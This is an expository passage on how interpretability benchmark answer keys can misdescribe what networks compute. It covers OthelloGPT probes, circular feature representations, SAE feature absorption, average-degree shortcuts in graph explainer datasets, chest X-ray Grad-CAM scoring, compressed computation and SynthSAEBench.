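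Even the corrected board key may not be the only good one. It consists of 192 separate directions, one for each pairing of a square with "mine", "yours" or "empty". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that instead learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each of the three states, and a map from the activation to a matrix B that ties them together. Its score for a given pairing is

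score = rᵀ·B·f

This probe reached 99% accuracy with about 58% as many parameters as the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size gave only 85%, so the reduction in parameters comes from structure in how squares and states combine. Roughly 60% of the nearest neighbours among the learned square vectors were also neighbours on the board, a much higher share than for the same kind of probe trained on random codes for the board.

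Edits made with the new probe worked, as did edits made with the linear probes, and the linear directions can be recovered from the new probe's parameters. A method that reported squares and ownership as separate parts would fail against an answer key of 192 directions, even though this evidence does not show that its answer is wrong. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself uses the factored form. Choosing between the two answer keys would require testing whether the representation is unique.

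### Circles in place of single directions

An answer key can also label features correctly but assume the wrong shape for them. Most feature lists assume one direction per feature, but some properties may need a plane. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for this. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together, and irreducible if no such split exists. For example, the latitude and longitude of a place name might be independent, while dog breeds might each have their own direction, with only one active at a time.

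Engels and colleagues' main example is the days of the week. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days lie in order around a circle. If a day sits at angle θ, its coordinates are (cos θ, sin θ). The coordinates depend on each other, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and they aren't mutually exclusive, because both are nonzero for most days. The researchers report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions that involve counting forward in days or months.

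An SAE tends to split such a circle among many latents that point in different directions around it, so that one or a few can represent each day. Two latents could span the plane, but both would have to be active for nearly every day, and training penalises activity. Suppose a benchmark builder uses the plane's two axes as the ground truth and puts Monday on the first axis. Tuesday is then at 360/7 ≈ 51°, and a latent pointing at Tuesday has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the first axis and 0.78 with the second. A benchmark that requires 0.9 would count this latent as a miss, although it lies entirely in the right plane. The choice of axes is also arbitrary, since any rotation of them describes the plane equally well.

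Engels and colleagues based a search method on this fragmentation. They group latents that point in similar directions, rebuild the activations from one group at a time, and check whether the result is irreducible. In GPT-2, this method found circular representations of the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century.

Listing a circle in the answer key may still overstate what the model encodes. On a true circle, the points between Monday and Tuesday should represent times between them, perhaps late Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found that times of day shifted the activations towards neighbouring days. But in *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured the effect in Llama-3.1-8B and found shifts of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar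 size. When they pushed the activations along the circle towards the next day, the model's prediction of the hour in a sentence such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" hardly changed. Pushing in a direction outside the circle's plane moved the prediction by one to two hours.

They also moved the activations around the circle at constant speed at an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days, which suggests seven separate states that happen to sit in a circle. This isn't settled for every layer and model, because edits at layers close to the output had a smoother effect, and the pattern was less consistent in GPT-2 XL than in the two larger models. Still, correcting an answer key once, in this case from seven directions to a circle, doesn't guarantee that the new form is right.

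### Features that split or get absorbed

A key may divide features more or less finely than the model does. Researchers often test SAEs on the first letter of a word, because spelling gives perfect labels. The key has 26 features, such as "starts with L". *A is for Absorption* (2024) examined these features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, and found that many didn't correspond to a single latent.

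One cause is feature splitting, in which a feature that has one latent in a small SAE has two or more in a larger one. To detect it, the researchers trained probes that could use only k latents and looked for a jump in F1 when k went up by one. For example, if one latent covers words starting with a lowercase l, another covers words starting with a capital L, and the two kinds of words are equally common, either latent alone has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. With both latents, the F1 is 1.00. In Gemma Scope, F1 jumped clearly between one latent and two for the L feature, but not for the N feature.

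Absorption is harder to notice. A latent seems to mean "starts with S", but it doesn't fire on certain words that start with S, because a more specific latent fires instead and encodes the first letter too. The training penalty on latent activations encourages this. Suppose the model's activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. With a separate latent for each, both latents have an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2. A single latent pointing along the sum reconstructs the model's activation equally well with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41, but then the S latent no longer fires on "short".

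Most people would say the SAE has failed here. The network has a general feature for the first letter, and anyone who relied on the S latent to detect it would wrongly conclude that it was absent from "short". *A is for Absorption* gives this view some support, since it reports more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. The language model is the same in each case, so these differences come from the SAE.

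The other possibility is that the answer key is too coarse. The network may handle "short" as a single item, with its spelling stored as part of the word, and may never use a general "starts with S" feature for it. A probe would still find a common direction, because it is trained on labels that group all S words together. On this view, the latent specific to "short" is the correct answer, and wider SAEs show more absorption because they resolve finer detail. This explanation fits the effect of width better than the effect of sparsity.

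A causal test could separate the two explanations. Researchers could train a probe for "starts with S" on words that activate the S latent, such as "sand", and on words that start with other letters. They would leave "short" out of the training set, because the probe could otherwise learn something specific to that word. They would then remove the probe's direction from the activations for both "sand" and "short", and prompt the model for each word's first letter. If the model now fails on both, it was using the shared feature on "short", and the SAE missed it. If it fails on "sand" but still gets "short" right, it has another source for that spelling, and one general feature is too coarse a description. A result in between would mean that both explanations are partly true, perhaps with frequent words stored whole and rare ones spelled out.

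Synthetic data with planted hierarchies can show that the training penalty alone can cause absorption, but not that it did so in a particular language model.

### Signs that the key has the wrong form

A benchmark builder can spot some warning signs before anyone trains a network. If a change to the input alters the key's labels but not the correct output, the network may not need those labels. In Othello, swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move is such a change. The builder can look for others by checking which distinctions in the key make no difference to the task.

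A probe that stays at the same mediocre accuracy in every layer is another reason for doubt, especially if a simple partial strategy would explain that accuracy. Features that a network builds up usually become easier to read over at least some layers. In the OthelloGPT table, the linear probe's accuracy with black-and-white labels varies by less than one percentage point across eight layers, while with mine-and-yours labels it rises from 90.8% to 99.5%.

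A large gap between linear and nonlinear probes is also worth investigating if it appears in the trained network but not in a random one. The network may encode the key's property nonlinearly, or the nonlinear probe may be computing that property from simpler features. A builder can split the data by a variable the key ignores, such as whose turn it is, and train a linear probe on each part. If accuracy jumps, as it did with odd and even moves, the ignored variable probably belongs in the key. Neurons that respond to opposite things in different contexts are a clue to which variable to try.

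With SAEs, the usual symptom is a group of latents that each match an item with high precision and low recall. If the latents point in similar directions, the item may be a circle or another curved shape, so the activations they reconstruct together are worth plotting. If the group appears only in very sparse SAEs, the problem is more likely to be in the SAE than in the key. When a key lists a continuous quantity, the builder can edit the activations to values between those seen in the data. If the output stays constant and then jumps, this suggests that the key should list separate states.

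## The model solves the task by a different rule

OthelloGPT tracked the board described in its answer key, but represented it in a different form. A network can also reach perfect accuracy without using the listed features at all, when a second rule gives the same labels on the training data as the rule the builder had in mind.

### Average degree as a second rule in graph datasets

The usual datasets for testing explainers on graph networks start from random graphs and attach a motif that determines the label. The motif's nodes are then treated as the ground-truth explanation. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three kinds of network on four such datasets. Two of them, GIN and GC, are convolutional, which means that each round of passing information between neighbouring nodes has its own trained weights. The third, GESN, is recursive and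 updates the nodes with random weights that are never trained. All three classified every training and test graph correctly.

The researchers then ran explainers that score each node. Integrated Gradients adds up how strongly the output responds as the input moves from a blank baseline to its actual value. The network's output is a weighted sum over nodes, and CAM scores each node by its share of that sum. The benchmark score is the area under the ROC curve, computed over the nodes of each graph, so random guessing gives 0.5.

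With the recursive network, both explainers scored only 0.70 to 0.81 on three of the datasets. Fontanesi and colleagues traced this to a second rule. The average degree of a graph is the mean number of links per node, and on those three datasets a single threshold on it separates the classes perfectly:

| Dataset | Class 0 contains | Class 1 contains | Average degree, class 0 | Average degree, class 1 |
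|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | no motif | 3×3 grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 |
| BA2Motif | ring of five nodes | house | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| GridHouse | grid or house | grid and house | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 |
| HouseColors | blue house | green house | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 |

The reason is easiest to see in BA2Motif. A house is a ring of five nodes with one extra link across it. Each link adds 2 to the sum of the degrees, so in a graph of 25 nodes one extra link raises the average degree by 2/25 = 0.08, which is exactly the gap in the table. A network can therefore separate the classes by counting links, without locating a house. Degree is also easy for a graph network to compute. When all nodes start with the same features, as they do in these three datasets, adding up the features of a node's neighbours gives a result proportional to the number of neighbours.

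Fontanesi and colleagues wrote a second answer key, which marks the nodes with more than three neighbours because they pull the average up. They then scored the same explainers on the same networks again:

| Dataset | Network | Integrated Gradients, motif key | Integrated Gradients, degree key | CAM, motif key | CAM, degree key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | GESN | 0.808 | 1.0 | 0.806 | 1.0 |
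| BA2grid | GIN | 0.863 | 1.0 | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| BA2grid | GC | 0.904 | 0.952 | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| BA2Motif | GESN | 0.776 | 1.0 | 0.769 | 1.0 |
| BA2Motif | GIN | 1.0 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| BA2Motif | GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |
| GridHouse | GESN | 0.777 | 0.987 | 0.696 | 1.0 |
| GridHouse | GIN | 0.834 | 1.0 | 0.903 | 0.847 |
| GridHouse | GC | 0.823 | 1.0 | 0.953 | 0.9 |

On BA2Motif with the recursive network, CAM's score rose from 0.769 to 1.0 although neither the explainer nor the network had changed. On GridHouse, the new key also reversed the ranking for that network. Integrated Gradients had led CAM by 0.777 to 0.696, but CAM now led by 1.0 to 0.987. That last gap is too small to mean much, but the order of the two explainers also reversed for both convolutional networks on all three datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. The choice of key therefore largely determines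 which explainer ranks higher.

### Did the network really use average degree?

The evidence for the second key is partly circular. Fontanesi and colleagues inspected the explanations by hand to work out which rule each network had learned, then scored the same explanations against that rule, so good scores were to be expected. The degree ranges come from the data alone, so they independently show that the second rule works, but not that any network uses it. The cut-off is also a choice, because the second key leaves out nodes with exactly three neighbours even though they raise an average that is close to 2.

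Integrated Gradients adds little support, because it also reached 1.0 on the degree key for some of the convolutional networks, even though Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that those networks solved the tasks with the motifs. They suggest that gradients favour nodes with many neighbours when node features carry no information. If so, Integrated Gradients would have done well on the degree key whichever rule the recursive network followed.

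CAM is better evidence because it divides up the network's actual output. Its score on the degree key rose to 1.0 on all three datasets for the recursive network and fell on all three for GIN. For GC, it fell on two datasets but rose from 0.843 to 0.965 on BA2Motif, so GC may also have relied on degree there.

HouseColors works as a control because its two classes have the same range of average degree, so the networks can't use the second rule. Both explainers scored at least 0.947 on the original key with all three networks, so they can evidently find a house when a recursive network has to use one to solve the task. The control is only rough because the nodes in HouseColors carry informative colours, which also changes the explainers' task.

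A more direct test, which needs no explainer, could take a BA2Motif graph that contains a ring and add one link between two nodes in its random part, without creating a house. This raises the average degree from 2.00 to 2.08. A network that relies on average degree should then predict "house", while a network that detects houses should still predict "ring". Fontanesi and colleagues report no test of this kind. The degree key is therefore a well-supported guess for the recursive network, and neither key is firmly established for the convolutional ones.

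*DT+GNN* (2022) describes a graph network whose steps are decision trees, so people can read its rules without an explainer. When trained to tell houses from rings, the network learned what a house is and treated every ring as "not a house". On Tree-Cycles, another standard dataset, the task is to pick out the nodes that belong to a ring, and the network did this by checking whether a node's neighbours had exactly two links each. The researchers argue that the correct explanation for such a node lies in its neighbours' neighbours, because they give the neighbours their two links. This evidence comes from one architecture, but it shows that training can find rules based on degree.

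### Other ways in which graph benchmarks go wrong

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) had already described several pitfalls in these datasets, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* summarises those pitfalls. A network may predict one class by default, as DT+GNN did with the rings, or need only part of a motif, as with the house and its triangle. In both cases the benchmark penalises a correct explainer.

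Another pitfall has the opposite effect, letting methods score well without looking at the trained network. Sometimes a trivial answer matches the key, such as listing a node's nearest neighbours or ranking nodes by PageRank, a formula that scores nodes by how they are linked. In a later comparison that the 2023 paper cites, simple baselines such as PageRank almost always beat the more sophisticated explainers on the original synthetic datasets. A high score on those datasets is therefore very weak evidence that a method can interpret a network.

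The remaining pitfalls concern the network. If the network is inaccurate because it relies on the wrong features, an explainer that correctly identifies those features will seem to be wrong. The architecture may also make the network process nodes outside the motif, in which case no accurate explanation can consist of the motif alone. Checking the network's accuracy detects only the first problem.

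Faber and colleagues argue that evaluating an explanation without ground truth, by deleting the highlighted nodes and checking whether the prediction changes, can also mislead. Suppose a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains motif A or motif B, and one graph contains both. Deleting either motif alone leaves the prediction unchanged because the other is still there, so each looks irrelevant even though the network uses both. Deleting them together would reveal this, but only someone who already suspects the "or" would try it. Deletion also produces graphs unlike any in the training data, so the prediction may change because the input is unusual.

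Faber and colleagues therefore kept the idea of a known answer and built three new datasets to avoid these pitfalls. Explainers designed for graphs did badly on them, general gradient-based methods had mixed results, and no method did well on all three. Later comparisons haven't settled which methods are best either. In the 2023 paper, SubgraphX, an explainer designed for graphs, came first on one newer synthetic dataset, but gradient-based methods led on three real datasets. Another group found that the best method changed with the dataset and that explainers worked well on some architectures and failed on others. Some of this variation may reflect real strengths and weaknesses, but if different architectures learn different rules from the same data, even an explainer that was equally accurate on all of them would get different scores.

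Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, accept that a trained network may use one of several valid rationales, or a different one entirely. Their score compares an explanation with every answer on a list and keeps the best match:

score = max over listed answers G of |E ∩ G| / |E ∪ G|

where E is the set of nodes in the explanation. If the listed answers are the nodes {1, 2, 3} and the nodes {7, 8, 9}, an explanation {7, 8, 9, 10} scores 0 against the first and 3/4 against the second, so it gets 0.75. This removes the penalty for finding an unexpected but listed answer. It also gives full marks for {1, 2, 3} when the network uses only {7, 8, 9}, because the formula doesn't depend on the network. A rule that nobody has thought of, as average degree once was, isn't on the list.

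A later paper from the same Pisa group, *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025), takes real molecular datasets and searches for substructures that separate the classes within a subset of the molecules. The search uses the Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm, which repeatedly gives each node a new colour based on the colours of its neighbours. Standard graph networks can't distinguish two graphs that this algorithm colours identically, so a substructure found by its colours is one a network can learn. The paper provides 15 datasets and code to generate more than 2,000 others. It rightly calls the substructures "proxy" answers, because a network that could learn a substructure may still have learned something else that separates the same molecules.

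Benchmark builders can also plant the second rule on purpose. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) introduces MixMotif, a dataset in which a parameter γ controls how strongly each motif is associated with a type of background graph. At γ = 0 the background gives no clue to the label, and at γ = 0.7 it often does. The researchers trained one network on each version, tuned the explainers on the clean one, and then applied them to the biased one. They acknowledge that nobody knows the correct explanation for any single prediction of the biased network, and they test only whether an explainer exposes the bias. This is more modest and easier to defend than claiming that a particular list of nodes is the correct explanation.

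### Changing the network changes the explainer's score

In natural images, nobody can list everything that predicts the label. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, showed how much an explainer's score can depend on the network it explains. Following an earlier benchmark by Saporta and colleagues, they trained an image network to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays. Radiologists' outlines around the signs of disease served as the ground truth. The explainer was Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the regions that contributed to a prediction. Its hit rate is the share of images in which the hottest point falls inside the outline.

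Baniecki and colleagues then trained two versions of the network further, with an extra training term that rewarded heatmaps inside the outline in one version and outside it in the other. AUC in the table is the area under the ROC curve for detecting the condition.

| Condition | Network | AUC | Grad-CAM hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
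| | trained towards the outline | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | trained away from the outline | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | trained towards the outline | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | trained away from the outline | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The hit rate depends on both the network and the explainer. Grad-CAM scores 0.58 on a network that detects the condition as well as the one in the first row, so the low score in that row doesn't by itself show that Grad-CAM is a poor explainer. A low hit rate may mean that the network relied on something other than what the radiologists outlined.

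The experiment doesn't prove that the original network was doing so. The extra training term acted directly on the heatmaps, so the network may have learned to produce different heatmaps while still detecting the disease in much the same way. Other researchers had used a similar procedure to make explanations misleading on purpose. If that happened here, the jump to 0.58 shows how easily training can manipulate Grad-CAM, which is a weakness of the explainer. Covering the outlined region and measuring the change in the prediction would help distinguish between these two explanations.

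The training changed the scores of some other explainers much less. Baniecki and colleagues repeated it with three architectures and four other methods, and measured the share of the most important pixels that fell inside the outline. This share differed between networks trained towards and away from the outline by up to 0.24 for SmoothGrad, but by no more than 0.01 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network layer by layer. Retraining the network, at least in this way, would therefore be less likely to change a low score for layer-wise relevance propagation.

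### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

A small network trained on an exact mathematical function might seem safer, since the builder can write down what it should compute. Braun and colleagues built one in 2025 to test parameter decomposition. Methods of this type split a network's weights into a sum of components, each of which should carry out one part of the computation. Their network has 100 inputs and a single hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons, and its target for each input is

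yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

Most inputs are zero at any one time, and the rest take random values between −1 and 1. A residual connection, which carries the input around the neurons, supplies the xᵢ term, so the neurons seem to have 100 ReLU functions left to compute.

With 50 neurons, the obvious strategy is to compute 50 of the functions exactly and ignore the others. When an ignored input is active, the average squared error is 1/6, because ReLU(x) is zero for half of the values and x² averages 1/3 over the other half. Half the inputs are ignored, so the average error over all inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083. Braun and colleagues' trained network did better, at about 0.06, and its weights didn't favour any of the 100 inputs. It appeared to be computing in superposition, which means computing more nonlinear functions than there are neurons. The natural answer key was a list of 100 components, one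 for each function, and Braun and colleagues reported that their decomposition method could separate them.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the gain to a side effect of the design. The inputs don't reach the neurons directly. A fixed embedding first assigns each input a random direction wᵢ of length 1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and the network reads each output along the same direction. A hundred random directions aren't quite perpendicular, and their overlaps are typically about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03 in size. The residual connection therefore delivers

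xᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ, summed over every j other than i

to output i, when the target calls for xᵢ alone. To bring the total back to the target, the neurons have to produce

ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ, with Mᵢⱼ = −wᵢ·wⱼ

The numbers Mᵢⱼ make up the mixing matrix. Nobody had meant to include it in the task.

It would be natural to expect this extra work to make the task harder, but it makes the task easier. A version with two inputs, one neuron and a single mixing strength m shows how. The neuron's two targets are ReLU(x₁) + m·x₂ and ReLU(x₂) + m·x₁, and only one input is active at a time. Let the neuron compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and send (1 + m)/2 times the result to both outputs. If x₁ = 1, the targets are 1 and m, and both outputs miss by (1 − m)/2. If x₁ = −1, the neuron is off and the second output misses its target of −m. Averaging the squared errors over all the values of the active input gives

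loss = [(1 − m)² + 2m²] / 12

With no mixing, the loss is 1/12, the same as if the neuron handled one input and ignored the other. The loss falls to 0.069 at m = 0.1 and to its minimum of 0.056 at m = 1/3, then rises. A shared neuron inevitably sends some of each input's signal to the wrong output. All of that signal is error without mixing, but mixed labels include a little of it.

The full model behaved the same way. To vary the mixing matrix, the researchers replaced the model with an equivalent network that had no residual connection and included the matrix explicitly in its labels. As they increased the mixing strength from zero, the loss fell almost linearly, then rose again at high strengths. With no mixing, the network did no better than the strategy of ignoring half the inputs. A random matrix produced a similar advantage, so the advantage did not depend on any special property of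 the original embedding. The directions that the neurons learned also lay mostly in the space spanned by the eigenvectors with the matrix's top 50 eigenvalues, which are the combinations of inputs for which mixing helps the most.

Braun and colleagues had considered the residual connection but supposed that it only made a good solution easier to find during training. The later researchers tested this by training a network with mixing and then continuing its training on clean labels. If mixing had only helped the network find a good solution, the network should have kept that solution after mixing was removed. Instead, its loss immediately rose to the level of the obvious strategy or above.

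Braun and colleagues had also tested each network only on inputs as sparse as those it was trained on, which hid that networks trained on sparse inputs had learned a quite different solution from those trained on dense inputs. Sparsity had only a weak effect, which made them suspect that their model might not be doing quite the same thing as computation in superposition. The "probably" in the later paper's title is fair, because a set of weights derived from the mixing matrix alone had a similar pattern of losses but didn't match the trained network. Nobody therefore has a full account of how that network works.

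A method that returns 100 components on this model may still have separated something real, because each of the 100 inputs does produce its own response at the matching output. But the method hasn't shown that it can take apart computation in superposition, which the test was meant to measure. The answer key could also penalise accurate methods. The mixing term explains the network's advantage, so a good decomposition should include the weak links from each input to other outputs, but a key of 100 clean ReLU functions counts those links as errors. Comparisons between methods on this model would therefore need rescoring before anyone relied on them.

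### Getting the computation that the builders wanted

Removing the mixing matrix gives a clean task but does not produce the intended network. In 2026, another group of researchers trained the same kind of model without the residual connection. With the usual squared error, it learned half of the functions and ignored the rest. When they trained it to minimise the average fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

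The two-input example shows why the choice of loss matters. Without mixing, the squared error is 1/12 whether the neuron serves one input or both, so squared error gives no reason to share. With fourth powers, the loss on an ignored input averages 1/10 when that input is active, or 0.05 over both inputs. Sharing replaces that one large error with two errors half the size, which reduces the loss to a quarter of that, 2 × (1/2)⁴ × 1/10 = 0.0125. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried led to the same kind of solution.

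They also worked out how the new network operates. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons and slightly suppresses the others. This set is a kind of codeword, and the output weights approximately invert the code. To check that the codewords identify the inputs, the researchers placed one input's activations on the neurons belonging to another. The network's strongest output then usually matched the second input.

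Given the codewords, three numbers are enough to rebuild a working network: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and one overall scale for the output. Its loss is 13% higher than the trained network's. Hand-designed codewords did about equally well, so the particular sets of neurons hardly matter.

This is a much better basis for an answer key than the intended function, because it comes from studying the trained weights. It is still incomplete, because the weights within a codeword vary and forcing them to be equal makes the network worse. Heavily shared neurons tend to have smaller weights, but this explains only part of the variation. A decomposition method that reported the uneven weights would be describing something the network uses, so it should not lose points under a key based on the three numbers. The researchers plan to use the network for its original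 purpose of testing parameter decomposition.

### Two explanations of group multiplication

Researchers who study a network's trained weights can still disagree about which algorithm it uses, even on a small task with an exact answer. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2023) examined very similar networks and reported different algorithms.

The networks learned to combine the elements of a group, a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as doing a single operation from the set. One group both teams studied consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and has to output the single rearrangement c that has the same effect as doing both.

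According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for doing one rearrangement after the other. The network multiplies the matrices for a and b, then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for doing a and b and then undoing c. In the simplest version, which uses 5×5 matrices of zeros and ones, the trace counts the cards that end up where they started. The right c returns all five cards to their places and scores 5. A wrong c leaves at least two cards out of place and scores at most 3, so the right answer always has the highest score.

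Stander and colleagues concluded instead that the network works with cosets, which are families of related rearrangements. For example, one coset contains every rearrangement that moves the card in place 1 to place 4. If the first rearrangement moves the card in place 1 to place 2, and the second moves the card in place 2 to place 4, then doing both in order gives a rearrangement in this coset. Enough facts of this kind determine the answer, so no neuron has to multiply matrices.

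The two accounts are hard to distinguish from the outputs alone. The number of cards that return to their places is a sum of five terms, one per card, each equal to 1 if the rearrangement belongs to a particular coset and 0 if it doesn't. A network that checked these memberships and added the results would produce the same scores as one that computed the trace, so outputs that resemble traces support both accounts. The accounts differ on what happens in the hidden layer, which is what the answer key of an interpretability benchmark should describe.

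Wu and colleagues (2024) later found further structure in networks of this kind and proposed a description meant to unify the two accounts. They tested each explanation by trying to turn it into a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy, one that takes less work than checking every pair of inputs. The earlier explanations alone didn't yield a useful proof, while the new one did for many, but not all, of the networks. Both earlier explanations therefore seem incomplete, and a method that reported one of them would have scored lower on a benchmark that used the other as ground truth.

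A benchmark builder can avoid part of this problem by training a network to follow a chosen algorithm, or can look for rival rules before fixing the answer key. For an existing network, the most useful experiments are those where the rival explanations predict different results. For example, if a neuron only checks membership of a coset, swapping one of the two inputs for another member of the same coset should leave its response unchanged, which the matrix account doesn't require.

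## Synthetic activations with planted features

Researchers may never agree on which algorithm a trained network follows. With synthetic activations, the builder knows which features are present because they planted them. But the activations may not resemble a real language model's, in which case a method that does well on one may do badly on the other.

### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

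The standard version of SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768-dimensional activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assign each feature a random unit vector, then adjust the vectors to reduce their overlap. After this adjustment, each feature still has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15, on average, with the feature it overlaps most.

To make an activation, the generator first decides which features fire. It draws a number gᵢ from a normal distribution for each feature, and the feature fires if

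gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the intended firing probability and Φ⁻¹ gives the matching point on the normal curve. A feature with p = 0.4 needs a draw above 0.25, while one with p = 0.0005 needs a draw above 3.29. The draws for different features are weakly correlated, so some pairs fire together more often than chance and others less often.

The generator then applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. Each feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one of the four siblings can fire. "Dog" and "bird" could be siblings under "animal".

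Each firing feature also gets a strength,

cᵢ = ReLU(μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ)

where μᵢ is between 4 and 5, σᵢ sets how much the strength varies, and εᵢ is random. A child's strength also depends on its parent's. If "animal" averages 5 but comes out at 6, a "dog" strength of 4 becomes 4 × 6/5 = 4.8. The activation is the sum of the directions of all firing features, each multiplied by its strength, plus a small constant vector. About 34 features fire in a typical sample.

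Some of these settings are based on real models. The activations are about as long as those in one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the overlap is similar to what a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. Even if a billion is badly wrong, the overlap would not change much, because the overlap between random directions depends mainly on the number of dimensions. Real features may not point in random directions, though. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the number of features, their correlations and the depth of the trees are guesses.

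### Scoring an SAE against the planted features

SAE architectures differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents:

| Architecture | How it limits active latents |
|---|---|
| Standard (L1) | penalises the total activation of all latents |
| TopK | keeps the k strongest latents for each input |
| BatchTopK | keeps the strongest latents across a batch, so the number can vary between inputs |
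| JumpReLU | learns a separate threshold for each latent |
| Matryoshka | requires the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages them to learn general features |
| Matching Pursuit | picks latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over |

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that it reconstructs. This needs no answer key. SynthSAEBench adds two scores that do. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with planted features one to one and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs, ignoring their signs:

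MCC = average of |cos(latent, feature)| over the best one-to-one pairing

Suppose latent A has a similarity of 0.9 with feature 1 and 0.6 with feature 2, and latent B has 0.8 and 0.1. Both latents match feature 1 best, but only one can be paired with it. Pairing A with feature 1 and B with feature 2 gives an average of 0.50, and the other pairing gives 0.70. The MCC is the higher average, 0.70. A latent pointing in a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.15 with its closest planted feature, so the lowest realistic score is above zero.

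The second score treats each latent as a detector for the planted feature it matches best, and computes its F1 by comparing when the latent fires with when the feature is active. A latent can point in the right direction but still have a low F1 because it fires at the wrong times.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures, all in the table except TopK, with 4,096 latents each. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and F1 although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them best but scored poorly on both metrics, so someone choosing by explained variance would have picked one of the worst dictionaries. The best F1 was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained on the planted labels, so the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to separate.

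### Good reconstruction with few recovered features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used the simpler generator described earlier, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and no correlations or hierarchy. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the data.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance and recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

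The 7–9% figure gives every feature the same weight. In the second version, the most common features fire in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Given the distribution the researchers used, the most common share s of the features accounts for about

1 − 10^(−4.3 × s)

of all firings. An SAE that recovered exactly the most common 8% would have found the features behind about 55% of firings, and one that recovered the most common 43% would have found those behind about 99%. Whether 8% is a disaster depends on how much the rare features matter to the user. This can't excuse the results in the first version, where all features were equally common.

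The researchers acknowledge that real features are correlated and theirs are independent. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because three of four architectures fail even in the simplified setting and a more realistic one would be harder. Correlations do make an SAE's task harder in one way, by rewarding it for mixing features. But their data is also harder than a real model's in at least one way. The 20 active features typically produce a projection of about 0.45 onto an absent feature's direction, as calculated earlier. In SynthSAEBench, which has 34 active features in 768 dimensions, the projection is only √(34/768) ≈ 0.21.

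SynthSAEBench's features are correlated and hierarchical, yet the SAEs trained on it for a later audit had MCCs of 0.56 to 0.79. These SAEs included the three architectures that recovered almost nothing from independent features. The comparison is loose because the scores and dictionary sizes differ between the two tests, but it is evidence against the claim that more realistic data can only be harder.

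The features' independence may also have helped TopK. When 3,200 independent features each fire with probability 0.00625, usually between 11 and 29 are active in a sample. An SAE that always uses 20 latents suits such data fairly well. Correlated features would tend to fire in groups, so the number would vary more. The researchers instead attribute TopK's lead to its hard limit, which leaves training less room to find other solutions, but they also call the lead an artifact of the simplified setup. On activations from Gemma-2-2b, TopK showed no clearer advantage over random baselines than the other architectures did.

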